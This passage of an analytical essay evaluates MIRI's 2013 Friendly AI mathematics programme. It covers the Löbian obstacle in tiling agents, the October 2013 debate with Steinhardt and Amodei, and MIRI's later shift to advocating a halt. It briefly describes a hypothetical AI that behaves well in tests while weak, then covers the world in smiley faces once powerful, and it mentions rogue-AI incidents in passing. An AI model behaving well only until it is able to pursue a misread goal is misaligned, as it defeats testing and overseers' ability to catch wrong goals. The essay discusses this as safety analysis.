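This is a much better answer to Furcas than Yudkowsky's was, because research can recruit people and teach them something even if it never produces a Friendly AI. It also fits the exception Hurford had made for donations that buy knowledge. But Hurford had warned that such opportunities are rare, because few organisations measure their work well enough for anyone to learn from it. When Dai asked what strategic information MIRI's technical work had produced so far, Muehlhauser replied that it had produced very little, since MIRI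 hadn't been doing it for long.

The recruitment argument also has a problem. Dai asked why MIRI didn't recruit people for strategy directly, for instance through workshops, when people who came for the mathematics might drift into making AI more powerful. Muehlhauser replied that he had tried many times to get Yudkowsky's and Shulman's strategic ideas into print, and that even paying them more wouldn't speed it up. He also said that new donors and workshop participants most often told him they had found MIRI through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which suggests that mathematics wasn't the only way to attract talented people.

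Muehlhauser didn't abandon the direct case entirely. He thought humanity would be better off with more Friendly AI research on hand when advanced AI was near, and that MIRI and its allies might be the only hope if it came within about 20 years. If the recruits and lessons also count as benefits of Friendly AI research, all of this supports premise 4. But if movement-building and learning matter most, mathematics has to produce them better than the alternatives do, and Muehlhauser's main evidence was a few people like Christiano. He had mostly replaced premise 4 with a more modest claim that was easier to test.

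Paul Crowley, another commenter, thought the reasons sounded good but said it was a warning sign that MIRI had already decided to do mathematics and was now finding different reasons for it. Muehlhauser replied that he had once wanted MIRI to concentrate on strategy in 2013, and that reasons close to these had changed his mind. That October, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said his reasons for the change were somewhat different from Yudkowsky's. When two people reach the same plan for different reasons, their agreement is some evidence for the plan, but it is weaker evidence when they work at the same small institute and one of them has wanted to do the mathematics for years.

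## What became of MIRI's programme and of the field

Much of the mathematics that MIRI took up in 2013 concerned the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty an AI has in trusting the AI that replaces it. In June, the same month as Muehlhauser's post, Yudkowsky posted a draft paper about it on LessWrong under the heading *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. He had done the research with Marcello Herreshoff, and participants in two MIRI workshops had refined it. An agent "tiles" if it approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, which approve similar agents in turn, so that the same goals repeat from one agent to the next like the pattern on a tiled floor.

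### Trusting a successor

Suppose an AI acts only when it has proved, in some formal system T, that the action is safe, and it is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions one at a time, because a successor whose every move it could predict would hardly be smarter than it is. It has to reason in general that the successor's actions will be safe because the successor will take only actions that T proves safe.

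The problem is the last step. Write □φ for "T proves φ". The parent needs to know that □φ → φ, whatever safety claim φ happens to be. Löb's theorem implies that T can prove □φ → φ only if it can already prove φ itself. The proof uses a self-referring sentence L, built so that L is equivalent to "□L → φ":

1. If T proves L, then it also proves □L → φ, which is equivalent to L. It proves □L too, because it can check its own proofs. So it proves φ. In symbols, □L → □φ.
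2. Now assume that T trusts itself about φ, so □φ → φ. Together with step 1, this gives □L → φ.
3. But that is just L. So T has proved L, and therefore □L.
4. From □L and step 2, φ follows.

A system that trusted all its own proofs could therefore prove anything, including that a disastrous action is safe. An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system than its own, so it could build one whose system is only slightly weaker. But each successor would have to do the same, and after finitely many generations the system could not be weakened any further.

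The researchers found two odd ways around the obstacle. The first leaves the agent believing that standard set theory contradicts itself. The second, by Benya Fallenstein, adds a whole number k whose value the agent never learns. If k is above zero, the agent may accept what its successor has proved, after replacing k with k − 1 in the claim. The designers can make the chain of successors as long as they like by choosing a large enough k, but it isn't clear what k would mean to an agent that reasoned this way. The paper left open how agents that reason with probabilities, or have limited computing power, could tile.

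Yudkowsky wanted proofs because testing leaves some chance of error every time. If an AI rewrites itself 1,000 times, and each rewrite has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting its goals, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. A proof from true axioms adds no such risk. He admitted that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work, and compared it to describing perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a description isn't enough to build Deep Blue, but he thought anyone who couldn't give one was confused about chess.

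One commenter thought MIRI's research was very unlikely to be relevant, because there might be 10 billion equally plausible ways to model a self-improving AI and MIRI had picked one. The commenter asked why it shouldn't be modelled on the Chinese economy, or on a chess program that adjusts its own weights. They strongly preferred spreading rationality and concern for global welfare, and suggested leaving the technical work until people knew what advanced AI would look like. Yudkowsky replied that research has to start somewhere, and that a definite problem lets people say exactly what they can't yet do. This is a good defence of studying the problem, but premise 4 also needs a reason to expect that the answer will apply to the AI that people actually build.

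### The October 2013 meeting

Karnofsky raised the same issue that October, when he brought two sceptics, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, to meet Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript.

Steinhardt doubted that people had to build safety in from the ground up. He thought that the more technical safety work they did, the later they could add safety to a system. Amodei pointed out that researchers were already building vision systems without much thought for safety and without understanding how they worked internally. He doubted that an AI containing such parts would necessarily be dangerous.

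Yudkowsky was happy to put a well-understood learned vision system into a Friendly AI, because it would only supply beliefs. He worried about the parts that choose actions or rewrite the system. He thought that if someone first built an AI as a big conglomerate of parts, a Friendly AI project might reuse some of them, but nobody could fit a Friendly architecture onto the whole afterwards.

He also distrusted good behaviour in tests. In one hypothetical case, an AI works to make people smile. While it is weak, it can do this only by making them happy, and it passes 10,000 trials. Once it is powerful, it covers the world in smiley faces. Amodei and Steinhardt thought this AI implausibly brittle. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference perfectly well, and that the programmers had misunderstood what it was doing. An AI can correct its false beliefs when they lead to bad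 predictions, but nothing in the world will correct its goals if they are wrong.

Steinhardt accepted that getting the goals right was a real problem, but expected people to have strong incentives to solve it before AI became superhuman. "Great! Who's working on it?" Yudkowsky asked. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky expected that to still be true in 30 years. In the summary of disagreements that MIRI published with the transcript, Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to rally people behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard.

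Muehlhauser made what now looks like the most important remark of the meeting when he said that the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which is very different from what you would build if you were thinking about safety from the beginning. Yudkowsky had never had much hope of handing MIRI's results to a random AI project 30 years later, because he thought the project would need to have cared about safety from the start. So MIRI's mathematics could save the world directly only if a careful project used it and won the race that Furcas had described on LessWrong.

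AI developers took the easier route. Today's leading systems are large neural networks that companies train on enormous amounts of data, and Steinhardt was right to doubt that logical approaches would scale to human-level AI. Yudkowsky's point about tests has held up much better than those approaches, because it doesn't depend on logic and applies to trained networks that nobody fully understands.

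### From workshops to a 10% chance

Muehlhauser reviewed the first year in MIRI's *2013 in Review*. The institute held five workshops, which 35 researchers attended, and the December workshop produced seven technical reports. He estimated that MIRI published about as much progress on Friendly AI in 2013 as in the previous 13 years combined. It ended the year with five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher.

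Recruitment had mixed results. MIRI expected to hire two of the workshop participants. Nate Soares, who later led the institute, had learned enough mathematics from its list of recommended courses to attend a workshop that year. But the workshops led to less independent research than Muehlhauser had hoped, and nearly all the participants were under 30. The leading researchers he approached often complained that MIRI's work wasn't formal or clear enough.

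Muehlhauser was still encouraged in MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), where he wrote that progress on many fronts demonstrated that the agenda was "highly tractable" and set a stretch goal of raising $1.7 million that year. MIRI would do less outreach, because university institutes and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell were doing it well, and because AI researchers had begun to ask what they could work on. The workshops showed that more people could produce more mathematics, but donors needed to know how much safer that mathematics would make AI, and a large number of technical reports is poor evidence of that.

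He left in June 2015 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making offshoot of GiveWell. MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* describes his new job as looking for philanthropic opportunities in "nutrition science and other areas", though he later led Open Philanthropy's grant-making on AI governance. He donated to MIRI in late 2016, and said his reasons were strikingly similar to those another donor had just explained in public. That donor wasn't convinced that MIRI's agenda, or anyone else's, was what AI safety needed. But research closer to mainstream AI was growing quickly and was short of people more than money, so the donor thought a donation to MIRI's neglected approach might do more good. This is a much weaker claim than premise 4, because it recommends MIRI as one part of a varied portfolio, at the margin, in a particular year.

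MIRI was fairly optimistic at the time. In a public question session, MIRI (2016) reported spending about six hours on research for every hour on outreach. A year earlier, Soares had named five big open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. Scott Garrabrant then developed "logical induction", a method for handling logical uncertainty, which Soares counted as serious progress on two or perhaps three of the five problems. MIRI also added a second research agenda, on machine learning, which Soares attributed to new researchers bringing their own views. Jessica Taylor, who led it, said she would find it hard to think about alignment without thinking about how to train learning systems with feedback.

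In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety and had once been a MIRI research associate, assessed the older agenda. He estimated the chance that the research, if it reached maturity, would significantly help people build aligned AI. He put it at about 20% if little other alignment research existed, and about 10% after allowing for the other research that people would do.

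Dewey knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. Few AI researchers supported the work, although several had taken up other topics that MIRI had proposed, such as how to make an AI accept correction. Dewey had more hope for training AI on human examples and feedback, because an AI wouldn't need to copy human judgement perfectly. An AI with even a vague understanding of people could work out that they would object to being killed, and could ask them when in doubt.

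Soares replied that small early mistakes can be very hard to undo. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language made a minor choice about how to mark the end of a piece of text, and it was still causing security holes decades later. He also thought that AI might benefit from basic theory, as other fields had from the work of Shannon and Turing.

Dewey still wanted someone to fund the research, because few others would and he thought a 10% chance of it helping was enough to justify the funding. He thought MIRI was about the right size for it. But he clearly rejected premise 4. He also thought this kind of mathematics was worse than other alignment research at drawing people into the field, although attracting people had been one of Muehlhauser's main reasons for choosing mathematics in 2013.

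### From research to calling for a halt

From 2017, MIRI put most of its effort into new research that involved more engineering. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research had largely failed, in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. A year later, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

MIRI changed direction again in 2023. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and some of its staff found OpenAI's new language models more impressive than they had expected. The public and politicians were also taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. MIRI (2024) described its new objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. One colleague disagreed, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best.

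The agent foundations team, which had carried on the mathematical work, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about this research producing significant results soon enough. A commenter asked why an organisation that wanted a pause wouldn't also fund the research needed during it. A MIRI supporter of the decision replied that its leaders no longer had enough hope in this research, though MIRI still paid for some other alignment work.

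Work on the team's subject continued. In March, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched basic tiling results for agents that weigh probabilities and maximise expected utility. Abram Demski had attended MIRI's workshop in July 2013, and it took nearly 12 years to get from the draft paper's main open problem to basic results on it. That may be a respectable pace for mathematics, but it was too slow for MIRI's purposes.

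By the end of 2025 MIRI had a communications team and a governance team, and was doing only a little technical alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares had published a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the governance team had drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year.

MIRI's 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. Then, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, which helped roughly triple its reserves. These donors were mostly paying for advocacy, so anyone who gave to MIRI in 2013 because of premise 4 would need a different argument for giving now.

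All this counts heavily against the 2013 agenda, though not quite as its critics predicted. Soares and Yudkowsky gave up mainly because they thought time was running out, so the mathematics might have been useful if AI had taken another 50 years. But nobody in 2013 could choose how long AI would take, and Muehlhauser already suspected that the mathematics didn't fit the fastest route to AI.

The retreat is weaker evidence against alignment research in general. MIRI is also pessimistic about other groups' work, most of which it believes avoids the hardest problems. But its failure with one approach doesn't show that it is right about the others.

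### A larger field with an unsolved problem

In 2015 MIRI could still call itself the only organisation specialising in long-term technical research on alignment, but by October 2016 it was pointing to researchers interested in safety at OpenAI, Google, Berkeley and Oxford. Yudkowsky had expected nobody to be working on how to give AI the right goals even in 2043, but Russell's group was publishing on it by 2017.

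The sums are now much larger too. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 in a year. Its new funding of over $30 million was more than 17 times the $1.7 million that MIRI had hoped to raise in 2014, although it may have to last several years. Longview (2025), which advises donors, directed more than $50 million in 2025 to over 50 projects on catastrophic and existential risks. The projects covered biological risks and AI policy as well as technical research. Neither figure is a total for the field or includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

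Most technical alignment research now consists of training machine-learning models on people's judgements of their answers, testing whether models deceive or can help with dangerous tasks, and trying to work out what is happening inside them. Much of this work takes place inside AI companies, which have the strongest models and the most computing power, but which can also stop the work. OpenAI started a "Superalignment" team in 2023 to solve the alignment problem within four years, and disbanded it in 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

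Shulman correctly predicted that other people would pay attention once AI looked close. The field's growth is good evidence that alignment can attract money and talented people, but much weaker evidence about whether they can solve it.

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned publicly and accused AI companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), Anthropic's alignment lead shared his concerns and admitted that the company had no clear solution for aligning AI that powerful. That admission is more telling than the resignation, because the alignment lead's job is to find the solution. By the autumn, MIRI (2026) could also cite a series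 of incidents with rogue AI, and calls for a possible slowdown from AI chief executives and over a thousand employees.

### How much of the growth was MIRI's doing?

MIRI says it was the first organisation to work on alignment as a technical problem and that it played a central role in building the field. Independent evidence supports some of these claims. Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's research, but found that MIRI had been writing about the problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others were. A scholarly history, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, covers that period mainly through Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Paul Christiano, whose ideas about learning from people shaped Dewey's view of what was promising, did some of his early work at MIRI's workshops. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

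The evidence is much weaker for the mathematics than for the earlier writing and community-building. In his own reviews, Muehlhauser credits university institutes and Russell with much of the successful outreach, partly because they had prestige that MIRI lacked. Christiano was already interested in AI risk before the 2013 programme began. The research that grew fastest looks more like what Steinhardt and Amodei had in mind at the October meeting than like the tiling paper, and both men already disagreed with MIRI before that meeting.

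Some of these people would probably have started working on the problem anyway as AI improved, but perhaps several years later. If so, MIRI's main contribution was to get them started earlier, and its value depends on how much those extra years of research matter. Wei Dai had feared that MIRI's research might also speed up the development of AI itself. There is little sign that the mathematics did, since the companies that built today's systems used almost none of it.
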